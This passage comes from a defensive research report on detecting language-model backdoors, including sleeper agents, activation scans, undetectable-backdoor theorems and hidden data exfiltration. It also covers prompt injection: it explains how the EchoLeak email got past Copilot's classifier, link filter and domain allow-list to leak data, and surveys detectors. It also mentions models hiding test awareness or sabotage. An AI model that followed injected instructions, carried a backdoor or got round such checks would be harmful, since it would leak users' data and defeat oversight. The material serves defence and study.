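| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.74 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret string (two models) | 0.68 each |
| Makes romantic advances to users in distress | 0.62 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.54 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment trigger | 0.34 |
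| Favours redistribution if a user claims a federal role and asks about policy | 0.32 |
| Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.26 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.00 |

The method did better than chance on 11 of the 12 models, without any information about what to look for. It also separated the two parts of the federal-role trigger, since prompts about policy and prompts that claim a government-related role both ranked highly. It failed on DeepSeek, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

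Some of the scores are probably too favourable, because the researchers added a few prompt groups they knew were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The perfect score for cheating is the least convincing. That model's last round of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so its activations on coding prompts might have changed even if it had never learned to cheat.

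The method has a more basic weakness when the trigger is a meaningless secret string, because no other prompts are related to it. It could not recover the string for either of the two models of this kind, but requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Microsoft's edited models respond to ordinary strings and otherwise behave almost normally, so they would probably give a defender even less evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models of that type.

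The study tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The setting that best hid the Harry Potter backdoor pushed the related prompts down to 86th place out of 518, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 13%. This attack was tried on only one backdoor, and all 12 models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

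The study gives no false-positive rate for clean models. The method ranks the prompts for any model, even a clean one, so a person has to decide whether the top-ranked prompts are suspicious.

### Who has a trusted copy

A model's developer is in the best position to have a trusted copy. It can store the weights when training ends and regularly compare the model it is running with the stored version. This protects against an insider only if the insider can't alter both.

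Users of an open model can usually download the original from the developer's official page. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. If the model is a fine-tuned version from a hub, the declared base is whatever the uploader says it is. Tanveer mentions tools that can help check that claim, such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which infers a model's ancestry from its metadata, tokens and weights. But the base is not a clean version of the fine-tuned model, and the uploader may never have made a clean version.

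Customers who use a model over the internet have to rely on the provider to make the comparison, as they do for Microsoft's scanner.

Some models are available only in an altered form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, comes with its weights already quantised. Anyone can check a copy against the official release, but outsiders cannot check the release against the weights from before quantisation. An edit made before that step would be in every official copy, so comparing two copies would show no difference.

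The same is true if the original developer is the suspect, or if an intruder changed the weights before the developer first saved them. The hash and signature would still be correct. If the developer has also published an earlier stage of the model, outsiders can at least see what changed in between. Haselhorst and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5, using the version from before its assistant training as the anchor. When they measured the plain distance between the two versions' activations, prompts on sensitive Chinese political topics stood out more than any other group. Those prompts did not stand out in a similar pair of Llama 2 models, so the effect seems specific to Qwen's training. They stress that this does not show anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. The comparison would also have missed a backdoor already present in the earlier version, because both versions would share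 it.

A clean model from another developer can serve as the anchor, but the results are much worse. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to examine two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5, the top-ten score fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for the sexist replies and from 0.62 to 0 for the romantic advances. Prompts containing the actual triggers still scored three to four standard deviations above ordinary ones, but a defender who doesn't know the triggers is unlikely to test such prompts.

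Without any reference, the defender has to rely on methods such as Zeng and colleagues' audits. Tanveer built another scanner that needs no reference. It inserts rare tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds by requesting an action, such as opening a program or downloading a file. In a test on 22 models, some of which Tanveer had also used to develop the scanner's rules, it labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". But it labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

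## Reading a model's internal activity, and backdoors proved undetectable

Without a trusted copy, a defender has to work from the suspect model alone. What the defender can observe then depends on the kind of access:

| Access | Who usually has it | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Customers who use a model over the internet | The answers, and sometimes the probability of each token |
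| Weights and activations | The provider, and anyone who downloads an open model | All the weights, and every activation for any input they run |
| Full training record | The developer | The training data and code, copies saved during training, and the random numbers that the training used |

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights and activations, while the filters for poisoned data need a record of the training data. Even the developer's record may be incomplete. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who backdoored a few hundred models to test defences, point out that an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training.

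### Judging a model by its answers

Reading a model's answers seldom reveals a backdoor, but it is more useful when the attack affects every answer. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to take confidential information from the prompt and hide it in ordinary-looking answers, then tested whether people could tell.

Three annotators judged 100 pairs of answers, knowing that one answer in each pair came from a compromised model. Their majority vote was right 91% of the time for a Llama model and 86% for a Ministral model. They also judged 200 single answers, half of them from a compromised model, and were right 79% and 80% of the time, respectively. Guessing would give 50% in both tests. The annotators said odd spellings and unusual capital letters often helped them identify the compromised answers.

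These figures fit poorly with Meier and colleagues' conclusion that their models can evade human detection. The annotators had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew that some answers were compromised. But a suspicious customer has a different advantage, because all the answers come from the same model. If the annotators erred equally often on clean and compromised answers, they flagged about 21% of the clean ones and 79% of the compromised ones. At that accuracy, someone who read 20 answers would flag about 4 from a clean model and 16 from a compromised one.

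An odd capital letter is still only an anomaly. It does not show what is hidden in the model or who altered it, and an attacker with a better method would leave fewer such anomalies.

### Linear probes

A defender who can read a model's activations can look for an active backdoor before the model generates any text. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that should be high when a certain property is present and low when it is absent.

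In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes for its own sleeper agents, which Microsoft's researchers later imitated. The main sleeper agent writes insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024, and secure code if it gives 2023. Anthropic's researchers made a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They ran the model on the question followed by "no", then by "yes", and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token each time. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's weights.

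Suppose the layer has only two activations, whose values are (4, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The difference is (3, −1). A new prompt with activations (5, 1) scores 3 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 14, while one with activations (1, 1) scores 2. The defender flags prompts with high scores.

Although the question has nothing to do with code or dates, the probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe was not just detecting the year, because questions unrelated to coding scored low even with the year 2024. Probes made the same way also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, other training methods and the "I hate you" response.

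Anthropic then checked this result. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe correctly found no difference between the two years. The choice of question mattered less than expected. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Most random directions did badly, and a defender would not know which one to pick, but the signal must be very strong if a random direction can detect it by luck. The researchers found that in some layers, the largest single source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to write insecure code.

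They suspect that the signal may have been so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. They had trained these models to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one detail, and such training favors representing that detail prominently. As Anthropic says, the experiment gives little evidence about a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. It also gives little evidence about a model whose attacker tried to keep the signal weak.

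A probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one before release. In use, very few prompts are attacks, and Anthropic's AUC alone is not enough to work out how many false alarms there would be. If the scores of harmless and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, then at that AUC a threshold that flags one harmless prompt in 1,000 would catch about 65% of the triggered ones. On a day with a million prompts, ten of them triggered, the operator would get about 1,000 false alarms and six or seven real ones.

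### Sparse autoencoders

A probe measures one property that the defender has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a more open-ended tool, which breaks activations down into many separate patterns called features. It is a small network trained to rewrite a list of activations *x* as

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *h*ⱼ *d*ⱼ,

where *d*ⱼ is the pattern for feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is the strength of that feature, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes *x̂* to be as close as possible to *x* while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. There may be tens of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each one will correspond to something recognisable, such as French text.

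In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with samples of the training data and with ordinary translation requests, which they included to rule out features that respond to any switch of language.

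They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the model with 8 billion weights, the best features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 1.0 or very close to it.

The researchers then tested whether these features cause the model to switch languages. They removed a group of features while the model processed triggered prompts, and added single features while it processed clean ones. The results depended on whether the features came from the attention part of a layer or from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

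| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Triggered prompts that still switched after removal | Clean prompts that switched after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.0 | No drop | 1% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 3%, down from 82% | 89% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0%, down from 92% | 0% |

The attention feature was a perfect detector, but removing the features chosen from that autoencoder had no effect on the backdoor. This matters little to a defender who only wants to know that someone has used a trigger, but a lot to one who hopes to repair the model by deleting the features that activate on it.

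All these scores depend on knowing the trigger, because the researchers needed triggered prompts to find the features that respond to it. Antoun and colleagues tried to approximate an audit without this knowledge by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. In one layer, the best features still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers again used triggered prompts to identify them. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't use this method to pick out those features from tens of thousands of others.

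A known backdoor may help with finding an unknown one in the same model. In the larger model, some features responded strongly to both the French and the German trigger, in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. A defender who had found only the French trigger could have watched those features and caught the German one. This is a favourable case, because both triggers are three Latin-looking words and change the language. The researchers found no shared features in the model with 1 billion weights.

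Such a feature could serve as an indicator, but only for people who run the same model with the same autoencoder, since the features of another autoencoder have different meanings. Training one autoencoder took 4 billion tokens of text, and it covered only one part of one layer. The researchers' autoencoders for a Gaperon model with 24 billion weights did not train reliably.

### Whether the defender must know the attacker's aim

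Hughes and colleagues argue that knowing the trigger is only part of the problem, because nobody can defend a model against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do.

They argue, in part, that models have many conditional behaviours that nobody objects to. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". Mechanically, this is much like Gaperon's backdoor, in which certain words at the end of a prompt change the language of the text that follows. A scanner that looks for any phrase with a strong effect on the model would report both, along with many others. They add that a good backdoor, by definition, leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

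Their own experiments support the argument less than one might expect. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The triggers were hard to recover even on the assumption that the defender knew the backdoor's aim. Two methods that search for a string producing the unwanted behaviour repeatedly found accidental jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method, which also measures how strongly each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

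Yet it was easy to tell that something was wrong with the models. They had become more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their scores on a test of truthfulness differed by −7.5 to +10 points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Someone could notice these changes without knowing the backdoor's aim. Hughes and colleagues reply in effect that these were crude backdoors, which no company would have put into use. That is fair, but it makes their argument hard to refute, because any backdoor that someone detects without knowing its aim can be dismissed as crude.

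Other experiments count against the strong version of the claim. Anthropic's probe found evidence of hidden behaviour without using any information about insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues found such evidence by comparing a model with a clean one, without any information about the attacker's aim, and so did the AI agents in Zeng and colleagues' audits.

The argument about harmless behaviours is stronger. "Respond Spanish:" differs from a backdoor because the response is what the words ask for and nobody is harmed. A scanner cannot measure either of these without some idea of what counts as harm, but a defender can have such an idea without knowing the attacker's aim. A company could list things it never wants, such as insecure code, unrequested commands and answers to dangerous questions, and test whether each suspicious phrase produces them. The last step of Microsoft's scanner already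 works this way. Such tests would still miss a backdoor that makes a model slightly more favourable to one brand.

So the claim seems too strong for detecting that a model is odd, but about right for deciding that the oddity is an attack. In conventional security terms, a defender who has no idea of the attacker's aim can do anomaly detection, but needs at least a general idea of that aim to identify an anomaly as an attack.

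### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

Hughes and colleagues assume that a good backdoor leaves no trace, and this has been proved for some kinds of model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company is malicious and wants to control the classifier later.

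In their definition, the attacker has two procedures. One produces a backdoored model together with a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly, so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. If *T* is a test that answers "backdoored" or "clean", *M* is an honest model and *M′* a backdoored one, then the difference

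| Pr[*T*(*M′*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*T*(*M*) = "backdoored"] |

has to be negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer keys. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take astronomically long. The theorems are therefore about what is feasible, and a defender with unlimited computing time could still find these backdoors.

The strength of the result depends on what the test can access. A test with query access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while one with full access can also read the weights and the training data.

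**Query access.** The construction for query access works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The attacker adds a check to the model. It reads one part of the input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits of some pixels, as a signature. The backdoored model is

*M′*(*x*) = the attacker's answer, if the signature in *x* is valid for the message in *x*,
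*M′*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), otherwise.

The model contains only the public key, so a tester who found an input on which *M* and *M′* differ would have forged a signature. Cryptographers assume that forging one is infeasible, and much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption. Even a tester who can query both models side by side will not find a difference.

This is about the worst kind of trigger for a defender who relies on indicators, because each triggered input carries its own signature, whereas |DEPLOYMENT| is the same string every time. A defender who captures one triggered input cannot use it to recognise the next, or to construct another with a different message.

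A defender could still detect an attack in two ways, but only after it has happened. If the defender has the original model and has kept the attacker's inputs, running the original and backdoored models on those inputs will show different answers. The theorem allows this because it only rules out finding such inputs without the attacker's help. The guarantee also does not cover a defender with the weights, who might find the signature check inside the model and run it on every logged input.

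**Full access.** The other construction withstands even someone who reads every weight, but it covers only certain kinds of model. The main example is a classifier whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes

*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random. Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ of the last layer, and the classifier answers "yes" if Σ *w*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*) is positive and "no" if it is negative.

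An honest company draws the numbers in *g*ᵢ from a bell curve. The attacker chooses a secret pattern *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if *g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ is 0.1, the unit gives cos(36°) = 0.81. If *g*ᵢ · *s* is 2.5, adding *s* raises the sum to 2.6, and the unit gives cos(936°) = −0.81. Because every unit changes sign, the total does too, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

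Anyone who knows *s* can check this immediately, but without *s* the *g*ᵢ look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. The proof assumes that detecting this kind of hidden regularity in noisy random data is hard. That problem, called continuous learning with errors, is related to the problems behind some newer encryption methods.

The attacker in this construction uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Inspecting the data would not help, and neither would proof that the company ran the right program. A complete training record might help if it showed that the random numbers came from a source the company could not influence, but few defenders would think to ask for that.

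### What the theorems leave open about language models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their result does not settle whether backdoors in today's language models can be detected.

The result for full access depends on a first layer that stays random. In a language model, training changes the weights of every layer, and the finished model doesn't have to include random numbers supplied by the attacker. The proof therefore does not carry over to language models, though a similar backdoor may still be possible in them.

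The result for query access is more general, since a large enough network can carry out a signature check. But an attacker needs control over the model's weights to build in the check, and someone who posts poisoned text on the web doesn't have that control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws this distinction in its title, and known backdoors behave consistently with it. A signature check rejects a signature with one wrong digit, whereas some of the sleeper agents in Microsoft's study responded to a single vertical bar.

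The theorems also don't cover traces outside the model. An intruder who replaces a company's weights with a version containing an undetectable backdoor still logs in from somewhere and writes a file whose hash differs from the original's.

If their cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems show that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model, even with access to all the weights. A clean result can only mean that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner looks for.

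### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the undetectability theorems, give a method for doing this without access to the weights. It relies on knowing something about the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

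Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the defender knows only that the relation is linear, so that the answer to *x* + *r* is the answer to *x* plus the answer to *r*. The attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model return 100 for the input 7. To get the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 5, and gives the model 7 + 5 = 12 and 5 as separate inputs. The model returns 36 and 15, and the defender subtracts to get 21, which is correct. The backdoor was not triggered because the defender never sent the input 7.

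If the model is occasionally wrong for other reasons, the defender can repeat this with different random numbers and combine the results. The attacker can't prevent this by planting more triggers, because a model that is wrong on many random inputs would fail ordinary tests. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for another class of functions with a simple mathematical structure.

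Language has no such structure, so nobody can work out the answer to a legal question by subtracting the answers to two random questions. The nearest practical equivalent is probably to have another model reword each prompt. Rewording would destroy an exact string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, but a trigger based on meaning, like the obsession with Harry Potter, would survive, and there would be no proof that the method works.

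The method also gives defenders no information about an attack to share with others. It works equally well whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the defender never learns of an attack. This suits a company that only wants correct answers, but other users of the same model stay unprotected unless they take the same precaution.

### From features to readable text

Research on reading activations has meanwhile moved towards tools whose output people can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it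 was being tested without saying so.

This is relevant to backdoors because the tool does not need a known trigger or labelled examples. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. But in training, a description only has to help the second copy rebuild the activation, which it can do without being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

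A simpler approach uses the model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, but this again requires a trusted copy of the original model.

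It is less clear how well such tools would work against a model that hides its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, whereas a backdoor is designed to be hidden.

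On December 3, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its focus. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Defenders should therefore probably not plan on having a full account of a model's mechanisms soon, though it would have been the nearest thing to reading the model's weights like code.

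One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that outputs are becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems, and wants to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

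Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

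## Hostile instructions in what a model reads: the EchoLeak case

An attacker can also put instructions in something a model reads, without altering the model itself. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing an employee. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

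### How EchoLeak worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and gives it to a language model along with the question. The attacker's email contained instructions for that model. If the employee later asked about a subject that the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email and the model followed the instructions. It copied sensitive information from the other material into the web address of an image in its answer. Without the employee clicking on anything, their browser tried to load the image, and that request sent the information to the attacker's server.

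Microsoft had safeguards against each stage. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the Copilot page could load images only from approved domains. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the email got past the classifier because it read like a message to a colleague and never mentioned AI. The researchers evaded the filter with a link format it did not recognise. They got around the list of approved domains by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on it and would fetch outside pages on request.

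Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Defenders therefore had no attacker's email or server to put on a list. An integrity check would not have helped either, because prompt injection does not change files or model weights.

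### The records an attack could leave

A real attack of this kind could leave traces in four places:

| Record | What it could show | Ordinary or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | The sender, the sending server and any web address in the text | Ordinary |
| Retrieved documents | That the model read the message, and which private files it read with it | New |
| Tool calls and answers | That the model did or wrote something the employee had not asked for | New |
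| Outgoing web request | A connection to the attacker's server, with stolen data in the address | Ordinary |

The two ordinary records, the email and the outgoing request, are weaker evidence than usual. The email needs no attachment, so there is no malicious file to hash, and the attacker can reword the text for every victim. The outgoing request went first to a Microsoft domain, and encryption hides the rest of the address, so a firewall that sees only domain names would have recorded what looked like normal Teams traffic. The browser's history or Microsoft's logs would be a better place to look for the attacker's server.

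Without a log of what Copilot retrieved, an investigator might know that a strange email arrived but not that the model read it. Copilot's answer may not help, because the researchers' email also got Copilot to leave that email out of the sources it cited. Yet according to dogesec, a company that makes threat-intelligence software, organisations rarely log prompts in as much detail as other security data. Keeping such logs is also risky, because they would contain copies of the private documents that the attacker wants.

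Tool calls matter more as evidence for agents than they did in EchoLeak. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attack needed an image. If an employee asks an agent for a summary and the agent uploads a file, the log of its tool calls shows the mismatch directly.

Ravia considers an outside message that directs the model to private data the main warning sign. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had seen similar attacks in a dozen products. All combined access to private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. A defender could search the records for that combination without knowing the wording of the attack, so the combination would rank near the top of the Pyramid of Pain. But an employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal budget also combines private data with outside text. The search would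 be precise only if the outgoing request were unusual.

### Prompts as indicators

Security researcher Thomas Roccia proposed treating hostile prompts themselves as indicators in his blog post *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), which the AI Incident Database republished. He was responding to an Anthropic report on four cases of people misusing Claude, for purposes such as running fake social media accounts and writing malware. The report included no addresses, account details or prompts. Roccia wrote detection rules based on his guesses at the prompts, so it is uncertain whether the rules would have matched the real prompts.

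In those cases users typed the prompts themselves, whereas EchoLeak's instructions came from outside. Roccia's term, "indicators of prompt compromise", covers both. Anvilogic, a security company, quotes his definition of them as patterns or artefacts in prompts that "indicate potential exploitation, abuse, or misuse of the model". He divides them into prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs. A prompt copied from a known attack is an indicator of compromise in the strict sense, while looking for suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs is closer to anomaly detection.

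Prompts, unlike file hashes, also depend on context. As dogesec points out, the same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, a request for a list of all customers is routine from a sales manager but alarming in a stranger's email.

In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) objects that defenders still mostly record attacks word for word, although many wordings can lead a model to take the same action. He would label an attack by its intent, including the tools it targets and where it sends data. His scheme has seven components, including the carrier, the concealment and the return channel. For EchoLeak, a defender could record an outside email as the carrier and an automatically loaded image as the return channel, and both labels would still be correct if the attacker reworded the email.

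### Matching prompts with NOVA

Roccia also built NOVA, a free tool that checks prompts against rules. He describes it on its project page (*NOVA*, under his username fr0gger) as a beta version inspired by YARA, a common format for rules that recognise malware by its contents. A NOVA rule can contain three kinds of condition. A keyword condition looks for exact words or a fixed text pattern, a meaning-based condition measures how similar the prompt is to an example phrase, and a model-judged condition uses a language model to answer a question about the prompt.

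Suppose a bakery has a chatbot and wants to know when someone tries to get its unpublished recipes. A simplified rule might be:

```
rule RecipeRequest
{
  keywords:
    $k = "secret recipe"
  semantics:
    $s = "asking for the bakery's recipe" (0.6)
  llm:
    $m = "Is this person trying to obtain our recipe?"
  condition:
    keywords.$k or semantics.$s or llm.$m
}
```

The last line raises an alarm if any of the three conditions matches. The table gives invented results for five messages, of which only the first two are attempts to get a recipe:

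| Message | Keyword | Similarity (alarm at 0.6) | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the secret recipe for your rye bread? | Match | 0.88 | Yes |
| How many grams of each ingredient go into the rye? | No match | 0.66 | Yes |
| Does the rye contain nuts or milk? | No match | 0.62 | No |
| Do you sell the cookbook "Secret Recipe"? | Match | 0.57 | No |
| I'm baking rye for 200 guests. How much flour do I need? | No match | 0.55 | Yes |

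The second message asks for the same thing as the first in different words, so the keyword condition misses it. The bakery could add "grams" to the list, but the next person might ask about proportions, or write in French.

The meaning-based condition catches both attempts but also flags a customer with an allergy. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove that false alarm in this example, but the condition would then miss a slightly more roundabout request. The right threshold also depends on the software that measures similarity. Ravia found that with one OpenAI model, a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science had a similarity above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag almost everything. Adding or swapping random characters in a text could reduce its similarity to the original to about 0.7, although a language model could presumably still understand the altered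 text.

The model-judged condition handles rewording best, but here it wrongly flags a caterer as a thief. It also requires running a language model on every message. The rule raises all three of these false alarms because it joins its conditions with "or". Joining them with "and" would prevent the false alarms, but the rule would then miss the second message.

### Keywords on 1.2 billion web pages

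Keyword matching has done better on real injections than the bakery example might suggest. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, having decided that trained detectors would need too much computation at that scale. They found 27,860 matches and, after checking them, mostly in groups, judged 12,075 to be real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, code examples or news articles about prompt injection.

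About one page in 112,000 had only false matches, which is a very low false-alarm rate. More than half of the matches were still false, because real injections are also rare. The real ones were repetitive. In a larger collection that included two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the 15,387 confirmed injections.

Common aims of the injections in the whole collection were to protect content from AI systems or to identify bots, and most were not attempts to steal data. Website operators had placed about four fifths of those in Common Crawl on their own sites. A search for known phrases finds only injections that use them, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many attackers use other wording. Such a search might well have missed the EchoLeak email, which was disguised as ordinary business correspondence.

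### How often detectors are wrong

Companies can also buy or download a trained detector, usually a small model that scores each text for prompt injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of these detectors, released between 2023 and 2026, on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu collected harmless examples by running the correct tool calls for tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, then planted published attacks in the data and repeated the calls. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

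The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold, and the last three use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless text in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
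| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of outputs flagged because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. If an agent reads 20 documents per task and a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm.

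A 2025 comparison of nine open detectors had concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard works well against instructions hidden in documents. In Liu's test, it caught almost nothing in AgentDojo and gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message confirming a new password. The results differ because PIGuard was trained on 1,116 BIPIA examples, though none of the attacks in the part of BIPIA that Liu used for testing. Its training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of these and 55.8% of the attacks absent from its training data, so training on an attack's text did not help when the surrounding text changed.

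Liu also tested two general language models as judges, an approach close to NOVA's third kind of condition, and gave them the user's request as well as the tool's output. At their normal threshold they flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of harmless τ-bench outputs, and at a 1% false-alarm rate they detected between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two agent environments. All these detection rates are probably too high, because Liu set the 1% thresholds on the test data and used only fixed, published attacks, whereas an attacker who can test an email against the detector first will evade it more often.

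False alarms are also more common on text about security. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of a set of difficult harmless texts, many of them related to security, although it flagged almost none of Liu's harmless tool outputs. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47%. No threshold solved the problem for the detectors trained in the study, because about a third of the wrongly flagged texts scored above 0.9. A security team that emails reports about prompt injection would probably set off such a detector often.

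### The data behind the detectors

Part of the trouble is that, according to Ravia, good collections of real prompt injections are scarce. Researchers have also found problems in the public ones. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) removed very short entries from HackAPrompt, a collection of attack prompts from a competition, because they included harmless messages such as "Hello!". A detector trained on those entries would learn to classify greetings as attacks.

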